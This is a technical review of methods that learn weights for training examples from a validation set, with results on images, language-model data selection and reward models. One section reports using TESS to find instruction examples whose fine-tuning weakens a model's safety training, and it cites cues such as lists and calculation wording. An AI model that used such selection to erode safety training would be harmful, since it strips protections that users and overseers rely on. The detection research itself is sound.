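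*TANDEM* also proves that learning source weights is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose that each source's training loss equals its validation loss, and that the overall validation loss counts all sources equally. With equal weights, the overall training loss is then a constant multiple of the overall validation loss, so minimising one minimises the other. Each source's two losses are nearly equal when data are plentiful and the model sees each document once. Learned source weights are more useful when some sources are so small that the model overfits them, or when the developers want a different mixture from the one they have.

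### A function of the current loss

Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, compute the weight from a single input, the example's current training loss:

$$w_i = V\big(f_i(\theta_t);\,\psi\big)$$

V is a small neural network that maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and about 300 parameters, however large the dataset is. In effect, it is a curve of weight against loss. The algorithm adjusts the curve by one-step look-ahead, so agreement between an example's gradient and the validation gradient still pushes that example's weight up. But raising the curve at one loss also raises the weight of every other example with a similar loss.

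The learned curve rose with the loss when the training data had rare classes, and fell when 40% of the labels were replaced at random. The validation data thus determined which of the two contradictory hand-made rules the curve followed. On a million clothing photographs labelled from sellers' descriptions, the curve rose and then fell, giving the most weight to moderately hard examples.

The curve depends only on the loss, so it can't give different weights to the real ambulance and the mislabelled saloon, which have the same loss. *CMW-Net* (2022) makes the curve depend on the class as well, but it still can't separate these two examples because they also share a label.

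Shu and colleagues compared their method, Meta-Weight-Net, with Ren and colleagues' look-ahead, which gives each example a free weight. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 40% of the labels replaced at random, Meta-Weight-Net reached 67.7% accuracy, against 60.8% for the look-ahead and 51.1% for ordinary training. When all the labels were correct, ordinary training did best, at 80.0%. Meta-Weight-Net scored about one point lower, and the look-ahead seven points lower. Shu and colleagues also tracked the weights of ten mislabelled images during training. The weights settled under Meta-Weight-Net but kept fluctuating under the look-ahead. Sharing one function across examples probably makes the weights steadier, but the methods also differ in other ways. For example, the look-ahead clips negative weights.

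### A function of the content

A weighting network can also read the example itself. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, use a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 50 million parameters. It reads a text $x_i$ and outputs a score $\phi_\psi(x_i)$, and a softmax turns the scores in a batch B into weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp \phi_\psi(x_i)}{\sum_{j \in B} \exp \phi_\psi(x_j)}$$

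Calian and colleagues tried unrolling up to eight training steps, but used two in their main experiments because using more made little difference. They trained a separate weighting network for each dataset, then discarded the lowest-scoring texts and gave the rest equal weight.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a much simpler function. An existing model first converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers $e(x_i)$ that represents its content. The weight is then

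$$w_i = \log\big(1 + \exp(a \cdot e(x_i) + b)\big)$$

The logarithm and exponential only keep the weight positive. With one coefficient for each of the embedding's 4,608 entries, plus the constant b, there are 4,609 numbers to learn. On about 45,000 training examples for a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, this function did about as well as free weights.

| Form | Weight of example i | Numbers learned | Can it score new examples? |
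|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | $\psi_i$ | One per example | No |
| Source weights | $\psi_{s(i)}$ | One per source | Only those from known sources |
| Function of the loss (Meta-Weight-Net) | $V(f_i(\theta_t);\psi)$ | About 300 | Yes, from their loss under the current model |
| Function of the text (DataRater) | Softmax of $\phi_\psi(x_i)$ | 50 million | Yes |
| Linear map on embeddings | $\log(1+\exp(a \cdot e(x_i)+b))$ | 4,609 | Yes |

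### What coarse weights miss

An algorithm with fewer numbers to adjust is less able to fit chance features of the validation set, but it may also be unable to give different weights to examples that need them. The one-number model has training targets 2, −1 and 0.5 and a validation target of 1. Suppose that 2 and −1 come from one source and 0.5 from another. Both sources average 0.5, so the trained model ends at 0.5 however the sources are weighted. A function that assigns weights based on loss has the same problem. At 0.5, the targets 2 and −1 have equal losses and therefore equal weights, so their gradients cancel and the model stays at 0.5.

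A function of the content with one learned number can move the model to 1, just as free weights can. If each target x has the score 0.35x, where 0.35 is the learned number, the softmax gives the targets 2, −1 and 0.5 weights of about 0.52, 0.18 and 0.30, and the weighted average of the targets is about 1.

Real sources are mixed in the same way. Calian and colleagues found that most sources in the Pile, a large collection of text, contained some texts with very low scores. A source weight can't remove those texts without also reducing the influence of the good ones. But finer weights are not always better. They also tried weighting whole sources and individual tokens (words or parts of words), and got the best results by filtering whole texts.

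The number of learned quantities is only a rough guide to flexibility. DataRater has 50 million parameters, more than the number of examples in many datasets, but a network like this tends to give similar texts similar scores, which limits its flexibility. A large enough network could still memorise a separate score for every text.

A function that assigns weights can score new examples, but it may score them badly. If a new target of 3 arrives, the rule 0.35x gives it the largest weight, and a model retrained on all four targets ends at about 1.85. Equal weights would have put the model at 1.125, much closer to the validation target. The rule gives larger targets more weight, which worked for the first three targets but not for the fourth.

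### Why the usual objective gives poor scores

In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Yang and Li argue that weighting networks for language models score unseen data badly because of the objective used to train them. They start from ScaleBiO and replace its weights with the output of a network, $s_\psi(x_i)$. Let

$$\Delta_i = f_i(\theta_R) - f_i(\theta_G)$$

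be the amount by which the guided model, which also trains on the validation data, has a lower loss on example i than the reference model. If both language models stay fixed, the usual objective is to minimise

$$-\,\frac{\sum_i s_\psi(x_i)\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i s_\psi(x_i)}$$

This is the same as maximising a weighted average of the differences, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest difference. Suppose three examples have differences of 3, 2 and −1. With equal weights the average is 1.33, so the first two examples gain weight and the third loses it. Once the weights reach 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the average is 2.15, so the second example also starts to lose weight, although it is useful. Eventually the second and third examples both have weights near zero, and the scores no longer show which of them was harmful.

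Du, Zhao and Li had proved that free weights under such an objective end up with all the weight on one example. A network's outputs are smoother and don't concentrate entirely on one example, but Du, Yang and Li found that most of them still shrank towards zero. Longer training therefore made the selection worse, even on the data used to train the network.

The objective also affects which features of the examples the network relies on. Take a linear network with two standardised features, e and h:

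$$s_\psi(x_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_e e_i + \beta_h h_i$$

Let $c_e$ and $c_h$ be the covariances of the features with Δ, with $c_e$ the larger in size. Under the usual objective, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_k} = -\frac{c_k}{\bar s}, \qquad k \in \{e, h\}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average weight. The coefficient $\beta_k$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so each step keeps increasing the reliance on e, however much the network already relies on it. If e predicts Δ only by coincidence in the training data, the scores will be wrong elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that works in training but fails on new data. Du, Yang and Li call e the "easy" feature, although their definition measures how well it predicts Δ and not how simple it is to detect. Other research on shortcuts treats these as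 separate properties.

### Predicting the loss difference

Their alternative, TESS, trains the network to predict each example's loss difference:

$$\min_\psi\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_\psi(x_i) - \Delta_i\big)^2$$

An example with a difference of 2 should now get a score of 2, whatever the other examples get, so they no longer compete. In the linear network, if the two features are uncorrelated, the derivative becomes

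$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_k} = 2(\beta_k - c_k)$$

It reaches zero when $\beta_k$ equals $c_k$, so the network stops increasing its reliance on a feature once that feature accounts for its share of the differences. A misleading feature still gets a coefficient of $c_e$, so the new objective limits the use of shortcuts but does not prevent it. The proof covers only linear networks, and only while all the weights remain positive.

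TESS first trains the reference and guided models, with equal weights on the training data. It then freezes both, computes the loss difference for every training example, and trains the weighting network on these differences. The network can then score any other pool of examples. In one experiment, TESS needed 156.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 188.2 for ScaleBiO, because its models don't all train at once.

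The choice of inputs also matters. Du, Zhao and Li had found that a weighting network that took raw images as input and trained on small batches did no better than training without selection. The network in TESS is small and has ten inputs, which are the example's loss, the size of its gradient, and eight distances. Four of these are the distances between the example's embedding and those of the three nearest validation examples and the validation average, and the other four are the same distances measured between gradients. Scoring a new example therefore still requires a forward and a backward pass through a language model.

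TESS does not solve the two-level problem either. It compares the two models only once, at equal weights, so a loss difference shows which way a weight should first move but not where it should end. In the one-number model, if the guided model counts the training and validation losses equally, the differences for 2, −1 and 0.5 are 0.34, −0.41 and −0.03. These lie on a straight line, so a linear network could also predict the correct difference of 0.59 for the new target of 3. But a model trained on the two highest-scoring targets, 2 and 3, would end at 2.5. Choosing the highest-scoring examples can therefore produce a bad training set even when the predicted differences are exact, so the case for TESS depends on its experiments.

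### Separating safe from unsafe examples

In one test, Du, Yang and Li knew in advance which examples the network should reject. They mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems with 1,125 unsafe examples, in which a harmful request receives a harmful answer. The validation set contained 100 harmful requests with refusals. After training the network, they counted how many of the 1,125 lowest-scoring examples were unsafe. With random scores, about 30% would have been. They repeated the count on a second mixture that the network had not seen.

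With the usual objective, accuracy first rose and then fell to around 60% on both mixtures. Training the network on loss differences instead gave 98.6% on the seen mixture and 98.0% on the unseen one. The usual objective did as badly on seen data as on unseen data, so its failure was not ordinary overfitting. Its accuracy also fell when the two language models were already trained and fixed, so training everything jointly was not the cause either. Mathematics problems are easy to tell apart from harmful conversations, so the test does not show whether the loss-difference objective can find a subtle distinction.

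In a second experiment, Du, Yang and Li added a misleading cue. They gave every example three artificial inputs that were related to whether it was safe, plus random noise. They reversed this relationship in the unseen data, so a network that relied on the cue would tend to make the wrong choice. The table gives accuracy after 20% and 80% of the network's training.

| Cue | Objective | Seen, at 20% | Unseen, at 20% | Seen, at 80% | Unseen, at 80% |
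|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Loss differences | 98.8 | 79.4 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Strong | Usual, fixed language models | 98.0 | 72.4 | 84.7 | 46.3 |
| Strong | Usual, joint training | 93.4 | 78.8 | 76.0 | 32.4 |
| Weak | Loss differences | 98.0 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
| Weak | Usual, fixed language models | 96.5 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Weak | Usual, joint training | 91.6 | 82.4 | 75.6 | 55.6 |

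With the strong cue and joint training, the usual objective ended close to chance on unseen data. The shortcut accounts for only part of that decline, because accuracy on seen data also fell. The early results with fixed language models are a cleaner comparison, since both objectives did almost equally well on seen data. There, predicting loss differences beat the usual objective on unseen data by 7 points with the strong cue and 11 with the weak one. With the strong cue, however, its accuracy was still well below the 98% it reached without any cue.

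### Transfer to other datasets and larger models

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can weaken a language model's safety training, and Du, Yang and Li tested whether TESS could find the examples responsible. They used two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and again a validation set of 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. They fine-tuned chat models on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. A higher rate is better here because it means the scores identified the damaging examples.

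Averaged over three models, two datasets and three collections of harmful requests, the rate was 53.6% for TESS and 29.3% for examples chosen at random. The best hand-designed rule reached 42.6%. ScaleBiO reached 37.4% with free weights, but only 32.7% when a network replaced those weights and the usual objective was kept. When the network was trained on one dataset and scored the other, TESS reached 48.5%, while networks trained on the usual objectives of ScaleBiO and SEAL fell to 23.9% and 25.8%, below random choice. The experiment did not test whether a model trained on the remaining examples would be safer.

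On Alpaca, with a 7-billion-parameter model, selecting examples directly by their loss differences gave an average rate of 8%, worse than the 17% for random selection, but a network trained to predict those same differences gave 31%. The reason is unclear. Du, Yang and Li suggest that the network averages out noise by learning patterns that many examples share. Another possibility is that the network benefited from an extra input they added for the safety tests, which records whether a text contains numbers or words such as "list" and "calculate". They chose it because earlier research had linked harmless lists and mathematics to weakened safety training. They compared different objectives but not different inputs, so the effect of the extra input is unknown. It is unlikely to explain the whole advantage over the usual objective, which gave much lower rates within the TESS procedure.

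The scores also transferred from small models to large ones. Du, Yang and Li trained the weighting network using a language model with half a billion parameters, then selected data for one with 7 billion. This was about six times faster than using the large model throughout, and kept 78% of the compliance rate on the same dataset and 84% on the other.

In a more typical test of data selection, they trained the network on 50,000 instruction examples and used it to choose from a pool of 197,000. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the chosen examples solved 23.9% of school mathematics problems on average, compared with 15.2% when the examples were chosen at random and 21.3% when they were chosen by the best hand-designed method. Learning the scores took 13.4 hours, while ScaleBiO took 59.8 hours to learn a free weight for every example in the pool. On programming problems, the advantage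 over random selection was only 1.1 points, or fewer than two of the 148 problems.

Du, Yang and Li believe their work is the first to show learned weights of this kind generalising to unseen data. But Driss and colleagues also applied their linear map to new examples and larger models, and it improved on equal weights. They trained the map to reduce the validation loss directly, so that objective does not by itself prevent transfer. One possible reason for the difference is that the weights the map assigns need not sum to one, so raising one example's weight does not require lowering another's.

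## Measured results on images, language models and reward models

Any method that learns example weights uses a validation set that ordinary training ignores. Beating ordinary training is weak evidence for the method, because training on the validation examples might have helped as much. In a fairer comparison, the baseline is also trained on those examples, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little longer on a new dataset. The test set matters too, because one from the same source as the validation set can't reveal a proxy gap.

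### Wrong labels in small photographs

In 2018, Ren and colleagues tested one-step look-ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They randomly changed 40% of the training labels to other classes and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation. The test images also had correct labels and came from the same collections. Accuracies are averages over five random splits of the data.

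| Method | Uses the 1,000 clean images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 68.0% | 50.7% |
| Random weights | No | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| Training on the clean images alone | Yes | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | Yes | 78.7% | 54.5% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | Yes | 86.6% | 58.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Yes | 86.9% | 61.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the look-ahead method beat ordinary training by 19 points, but it beat random weights by less than one point. The random weights contain no information about which labels are wrong. Ren and colleagues drew a number for each example from a normal distribution, set the negative ones to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In a batch of 100, this gives about half the examples zero weight and reduces the effective number of examples to about 32.

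Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, meaning that they make it harder for a model to memorise its training data. Memorising is the main danger with this kind of noise. A photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat" 60% of the time and given each of the nine wrong labels only about 4% of the time, so a network that learns the general pattern without memorising the exceptions will usually be right.

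Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore needed neither a validation set nor learned weights. After fine-tuning on the clean images, the random-weight model and the look-ahead had overlapping 95% confidence intervals. CIFAR-100 is better evidence for learning the weights, because the look-ahead still beat random weights with fine-tuning by almost three points, and the intervals do not overlap.

Random weights help much less when the wrong labels all name the same class. In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to a single class, as can happen when annotators overlook an object and label the picture "background". This time the validation set had ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, random weights reached 69.5% accuracy and the look-ahead method reached 86.7%. On CIFAR-100, random weights reached 36.6%, slightly below the 37.8% from ordinary training, while the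 look-ahead method reached 59.3%.

Fine-tuning on the clean images was a much stronger baseline. A network that was trained normally, stopped before it had memorised the wrong labels, and then fine-tuned reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. The best competing methods, also with fine-tuning, reached 86.0% and 55.8%. Fine-tuning is a simpler way to use the clean images, and it came within about a point of the look-ahead with ten classes and fell about four points short with 100. Ren and colleagues did not fine-tune a random-weight model on this kind of noise, and that comparison could narrow the gap on CIFAR-10 further.

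### How many validation examples the look-ahead needs

Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the validation set on CIFAR-10, again with 40% of the labels moved into one class. With 15 clean images, one or two per class, the look-ahead's accuracy fell by about two points. Using more than 100 images brought no further improvement. Fine-tuning did far worse than the look-ahead with 15 images and caught up at around 1,000.

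They conclude that the validation set works more like a regulariser than a source of training data. A handful of clean images is enough to show roughly which gradients are helpful, and the training set supplies the detail. Fine-tuning has to learn everything from the clean images, so it needs more of them. On this evidence, learned weights are most useful when developers have tens of trustworthy examples, and their advantage may disappear once there are a hundred per class.

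In experiments with both noisy labels and unequal classes, raising the label noise from zero to 50% lowered accuracy by 6 points with the look-ahead and by more than 40 with ordinary training. At zero noise, however, ordinary training did slightly better. Ren and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in the small validation set.

### Rare classes

The experiment with handwritten fours and nines used a validation set of ten images, five of each digit. In the most extreme version, the 5,000 training images had 200 nines for every image of a four, or about 25 fours in total. The look-ahead's error rate rose by only about two percentage points, while inverse-frequency weights, balanced sampling, a rule favouring the hardest nines and random weights all did much worse. None of these baselines continued training on the ten validation images, so the experiment shows that the look-ahead can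 use a tiny balanced set but doesn't rule out that other methods could too.

Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024), in *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, rebuilt the algorithm for a course project. They first used CIFAR-10, with a single class making up between 50% and 90% of the training images. The look-ahead beat ordinary training at every level, and its lead widened as the imbalance grew. They then used a dataset of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic classes, with three validation images per class. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 65.6% for the look-ahead, 16.7% for a method that samples rare classes more often, and 14.1% for ordinary training.

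That gap is too large to trust. Guessing at random among seven classes would score 14.3%, so the ordinary model did no better than chance on this measure. It recognised only 7% of ordinary moles, by far the largest class, whereas class imbalance should make a model label too many lesions as moles. Something else probably went wrong in training the baselines. The best ten entries in the public competition that supplied the test images scored between 78% and 88%.

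The project by Patil and colleagues supports the claim that the look-ahead helps with rare classes. They did not test wrong labels, so the project does not check the label-noise results, where the baselines came closest to the look-ahead. They also did not test random weights or fine-tuning on the validation images.

### Choosing images with captions

Seven years later, Engstrom and colleagues applied exact metagradients to a much larger problem: DataComp, a competition in choosing training data. The organisers provide a pool of captioned images from the web and a fixed recipe for training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Entrants choose which examples to train on and are scored on the model's average result across 38 tasks, from recognising traffic signs to detecting cancer in tissue samples. Engstrom and colleagues entered the smallest version, with a pool of 12.8 million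 examples, although about a fifth of the image links no longer worked.

Their selection beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on the unfiltered pool. It overtook all earlier methods after a few rounds of adding and removing examples. The improvement is large for a benchmark on which many teams had already competed, and better training settings can't explain it because the organisers fixed the training recipe.

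The validation data were unusually similar to the test data. For 27 of the 38 tasks, Engstrom and colleagues used spare examples from the same dataset as the test images as the target for the metagradients. They set aside further examples to choose their method's settings, so the official test images remained unseen. Of the 11 tasks without target data, five were variants of ImageNet, which was itself among the targets. The score is therefore good evidence that metagradients can find web data suited to known tasks, but much weaker evidence about tasks the developers did not have in mind.

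The competition also did not test training directly on the target data, since entrants may only choose from the pool. ImageNet alone contributed more than a million labelled photographs to the target data, enough to train a good classifier. A developer who cared only about the target tasks and could train on any available data would first want to see how selecting from the pool compares with training on the target data.

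### Choosing instructions for a language model

In the same paper, Engstrom and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, from a pool of 270,679 instructions with answers. They selected data separately for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. They compared their method with training on the whole pool and with LESS, an earlier method that ranks training examples by their estimated influence on the target examples.

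| Training data | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Chosen with metagradients | 42.5% | 36.7% |

The gains are small, and the one on BBH is hard to distinguish from chance. BBH has 920 questions, so the gain of 1.5 points is about 14 questions, while the sampling error of a single score is about 1.6 points. MMLU has 18,721 test questions and a sampling error below half a point, so the 1.3-point gain over training on the whole pool is more convincing, though the lead over LESS is only about half as large.

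Validation data were scarce here. For MMLU, the metagradients used one example per subject, 57 in all, and another 228 were used to choose settings. For BBH, they used one example per task, 23 in all, and another 46 were used to choose settings. These are the worked examples that the two benchmarks provide for use in prompts. At test time the models saw five worked examples before each MMLU question and three before each BBH question, so even the baselines had some help from this kind of data. Engstrom and colleagues did not compare their selection with fine-tuning on the worked examples. Fine-tuning on so few examples would probably have overfitted, but the selection also showed signs of overfitting.

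### Filtering text for pretraining

Calian and colleagues trained their weighting network, DataRater, to reduce loss on held-out text from the same dataset as the training text, rather than on a narrow target. Fine-tuning on the validation data would be pointless in this setting, because it is the same kind of text as the training data. But the weighting may help a model learn a messy dataset faster by skipping text it would learn little from.

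The researchers used three datasets: the Pile, which has had the least filtering; C4, a collection of web pages cleaned with hand-written rules; and C4/noclean, a version of C4 with less of that cleaning. For each dataset, they tried discarding five different proportions on a small model and chose the best, which was 75% for the Pile, 50% for C4/noclean and 10% for C4. They then trained models of four sizes, from 50 million to one billion parameters, with and without the filter, and compared them on seven measures. The filter improved 73 of the 84 results, and more than half of the exceptions were on C4.

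Five of the seven measures were question-answering tests and one was loss on Wikipedia, so most of the evidence comes from outside the validation distribution. Three show the pattern for the largest models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a description, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

| Training data, one-billion-parameter model | HellaSwag | PIQA | Loss on Wikipedia |
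|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 41.5% | 68.1% | 2.35 |
| The Pile, filtered by DataRater | 46.2% | 69.7% | 2.24 |
| C4/noclean | 35.0% | 65.0% | 3.01 |
| C4/noclean, filtered by DataRater | 36.9% | 66.7% | 2.99 |
| C4 | 50.3% | 72.5% | 2.95 |
| C4, filtered by DataRater | 50.8% | 72.6% | 2.97 |

Calian and colleagues compare each filtered dataset only with its unfiltered version, but their results can also be used to compare the learned filter with hand-written rules, which is a harder test. C4 is made by applying such rules to the kind of text in C4/noclean. The learned filter raised the HellaSwag score for C4/noclean by 2 points, while the hand-written rules raised it by 15. C4 without the learned filter also beat the filtered C4/noclean on the other four question-answering tests and on Wikipedia.

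The likely reason is the validation set. DataRater's objective was low loss on text as messy as C4/noclean, whereas the people who wrote the rules for C4 wanted clean English prose. The filter did improve on its own objective, lowering validation loss on C4/noclean from 1.64 to 1.59. But low loss on such messy text is a poor target if the goal is a model that answers questions well.

The scores also show this influence. Many of the lowest-scoring texts in the Pile were rubbish by any standard, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long runs of blank space. Texts in languages other than English also tended to score low, although there is nothing wrong with them. More than 97% of the Pile is English, so learning from texts in other languages does little to reduce the average loss.

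With the most favourable dataset and measure, filtering also let a one-billion-parameter model match the final result of unfiltered training with 46.6% less computation, even counting the computation used to score the texts. Training DataRater took a further 58.4% of the computation of one such training run. The method therefore uses more computation overall if developers train only one model of this size, but saves computation if they train two or more, or use the scores to train a larger model.

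### Reward models

Driss and colleagues have run the most thorough set of comparisons, on reward models. Their training data came from Arena, a website where people see two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the loss on one vote is

$$f_i(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(\text{preferred answer}) - r_\theta(\text{other answer})\big)$$

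where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer wins. A model that scores every answer equally gives each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693.

They used 155,577 votes for training. Their main target was a set of comparisons in science, mathematics and programming, which they call STEM. Its labels came from people with relevant qualifications or from checks of mathematical correctness, rather than from casual visitors to a website. They randomly assigned 6,796 comparisons to validation and another 6,796 to testing. All weights started at one. After each segment of training, usually a tenth of a full run, they computed an exact metagradient through that segment and updated the weights.

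With equal weights, a model with half a billion parameters had a STEM test loss of 0.663, hardly better than guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which raised the model's typical confidence in the better answer from about 52% to about 57%. This improvement is large compared with what the Arena votes could achieve on their own, but the model is still far from a reliable judge of scientific answers. Loss can also fall because a model becomes less confident in its mistakes, even if it doesn't choose the right answer more often.

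### Weighting compared with selection

Driss and colleagues compared their method with three baselines that score each training example by its estimated effect on the target data and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best baseline, TRAK. They also had the lowest loss on three smaller training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. For each proportion of examples that the baselines kept, Driss and colleagues ran a control that kept the same proportion at random, which avoided the problem revealed by the random weights on CIFAR-10.

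The baselines did best when they discarded very little. TRAK reached its loss of 0.619 by keeping 90% of the votes. When the baselines kept only the top 10%, their losses rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, much worse than guessing. At that setting, the shorter answer had won in 81% of the votes that TracIn kept, compared with 40% in the full set. A reward model could learn from these votes that short answers are good, and then be confidently wrong whenever a longer one is better. Driss and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it directly.

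Learned weights took more computation. On 77,000 votes, they became the best option for the computation used only after about 58 hours of processor time, at a loss of 0.635. With less time, a selection method gave a better result. This comparison favours the selection methods because it leaves out the computation needed to search for the best proportion to keep.

### Weighting compared with training on the target data

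Driss and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative, training on the target data. They took 33,000 Arena votes and varied the number of STEM comparisons from a quarter of the 6,796 to all of them. For each amount, they tried adding all the STEM comparisons to the training set, using them all to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The last option gave the lowest test loss every time.

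The winning option is mostly direct training, although they present the result as a win for weighting over fine-tuning. With the full budget, it trains on 6,546 STEM comparisons and holds back fewer than 4% to learn the weights. The experiment shows that a small number of target examples can help more as a validation set than as additional training data, but not that weighting can replace training on the target data when those data are plentiful. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that, with photographs, the look-ahead gained nothing from validation images beyond the first hundred.

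### Short and long horizons

Most of the earlier methods for neural networks look only one or a few steps ahead. To test how much this matters, Driss and colleagues ran their own method with segments of a single step. A full run on 30,000 votes has 234 steps, so this version updated the weights 234 times per run, each time from the effect of one step. It did significantly worse than the version that differentiated through the full run. They suggest that short horizons may explain some of the disappointing results other researchers have had with learned weights.

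Driss and colleagues tested a variant of the 2018 look-ahead. The original computes fresh weights for every batch, while theirs keeps one lasting weight per example and adjusts it repeatedly. Short-horizon bias should harm lasting weights more.

DataRater seems to suggest the opposite, because it gained little from differentiating through more than two steps. But Calian and colleagues tried at most eight steps, out of tens of thousands in a full training run, while Driss and colleagues typically differentiated through 5% to 10% of a run. The two results are compatible if going from two steps to eight makes little difference but going to hundreds makes a large one.

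### Votes from bots and labels from a language model

The other experiments with Arena data used a target called Expert, which consists of votes on sophisticated questions from specialists' fields. It had 3,000 validation votes and only 547 test votes. Both sets came from the same website as the training data, so Expert was much closer to the training distribution than STEM was.

In one experiment, Driss and colleagues took between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes and added 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate the results. The flagged votes did the most harm when there were few ordinary votes, and learned weights repaired the damage in almost all cases. The weights on the flagged votes drifted downwards, although the algorithm had no access to the flags. On the larger mixtures, however, the weights clearly overfitted the Expert validation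 set.

They also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, vote on the same pairs of answers, and its votes matched the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, 45,000 human votes gave a better reward model than 110,000 Gemini votes, and combining the two was worse than using the human votes alone. With learned weights, the combination gave the best reward model of all. Developers can produce votes from a language model cheaply and in any quantity, so a method that makes them useful instead of harmful has practical value. But the weighted models also drew on 3,000 human votes on expert questions, and Driss and colleagues did not test whether adding those votes to the training set would have improved the reward model as much.

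### Adjusting weights for a different goal

The validation objective can be a different kind of loss from the one used in training, as long as it is differentiable. Driss and colleagues chose an objective that developers might care about, which was how well a reward model ranks language models from best to worst. They ranked the language models by the reward model's average score over all of each model's answers, then compared this ranking with one based on human votes. Because a ranking changes in jumps, they replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing metagradients.

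Rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rank error is the average number of places a model is out of position.

| Training loss | Weights adjusted to improve | Rank correlation | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Nothing (equal weights) | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Votes | Loss on votes | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Ranking | Nothing (equal weights) | 0.325 | 9.05 |
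| Votes | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |

Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave the worst result. A ranking depends on thousands of answers at once, so it gives little guidance about any one of them. Each vote gives clear information about two particular answers, and the model could still learn from the votes when the ranking was used only to set the weights.

Driss and colleagues ran the test nine times, each time on a different set of language models whose answers had not been used to learn the weights. The median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights adjusted for loss on votes and 0.95 with weights adjusted for ranking. The first two sets of results overlapped heavily, so for this goal most of the reliable gain came from choosing a better validation objective rather than from weighting itself.

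### Reusing the weights with larger models

Most of these experiments used a reward model with half a billion parameters. Metagradients are computationally demanding, so it is attractive to learn weights on a small model and reuse them on larger ones. Driss and colleagues kept the learned example weights fixed and trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Weighted training beat equal weighting at every size, both with a free weight for each example and with the linear map on embeddings. The training data in this test included 5,000 STEM comparisons, so the unweighted models had also trained directly on data from the target domain.

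For ranking, they learned the linear map on 50,000 votes and used it to weight all 92,000 in the training set. The correlation rose from 0.648 with equal weights to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from learning a separate weight for every vote. The map did better when learned on more votes.

All of these tests measure how well a reward model predicts human votes, correct answers or the ranking of language models. Developers build reward models mainly to train other language models, which learn to produce answers that score highly. Driss and colleagues did not train language models this way, so it remains unknown whether the weighted reward models would be more reliable than the unweighted ones under that optimisation.

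## What the theory guarantees about the weighted model

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including data and models that no one has tried in an experiment. However, most theorems about learned weights concern the validation loss, and their conditions are often far from those met in practice.

### When validation loss cannot rise

Ren and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no step of their one-step look-ahead raises the validation loss. Write G for the average loss on the validation set. The lemma assumes that the gradient of G changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and that no training example's gradient is longer than σ. Every step uses the whole validation set. The weights are the clipped inner products, $a_i = \max(\nabla G \cdot \nabla f_i,\, 0)$, without the division that makes them sum to one. The update is then

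$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$$

To a first approximation this lowers G by $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum a_i^2$. Curvature can cancel some of the reduction, but only a limited amount:

$$G(\theta_{t+1}) \le G(\theta_t) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{L\alpha\sigma^2}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2$$

G cannot rise if α is at most 2/(Lσ²). The published lemma allows steps n times as long because its proof mistakenly drops a factor of n when it bounds the length of a sum of gradients. Steps that long can raise the validation loss, for example when the batch is 100 copies of one example.

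A theorem adds a rate. Over a run of T steps, the expected squared length of the gradient of G falls, at its smallest, to C/√T or below, where C is a constant. Making this bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps, which is also the standard rate for ordinary training with random batches.

The proof assumes that the validation examples are also in the training set. If the gradient of G is not zero, at least one validation example has a gradient with a positive inner product with it, so a step on a batch containing that example reduces G. Without those examples, the look-ahead can stop updating the model even though the gradient of G is not zero. In the one-number model with a validation target of 1, training targets of 2 and 4, and a starting point of 1.5, both training examples pull the model away from 1, so both get zero weight and the model never moves.

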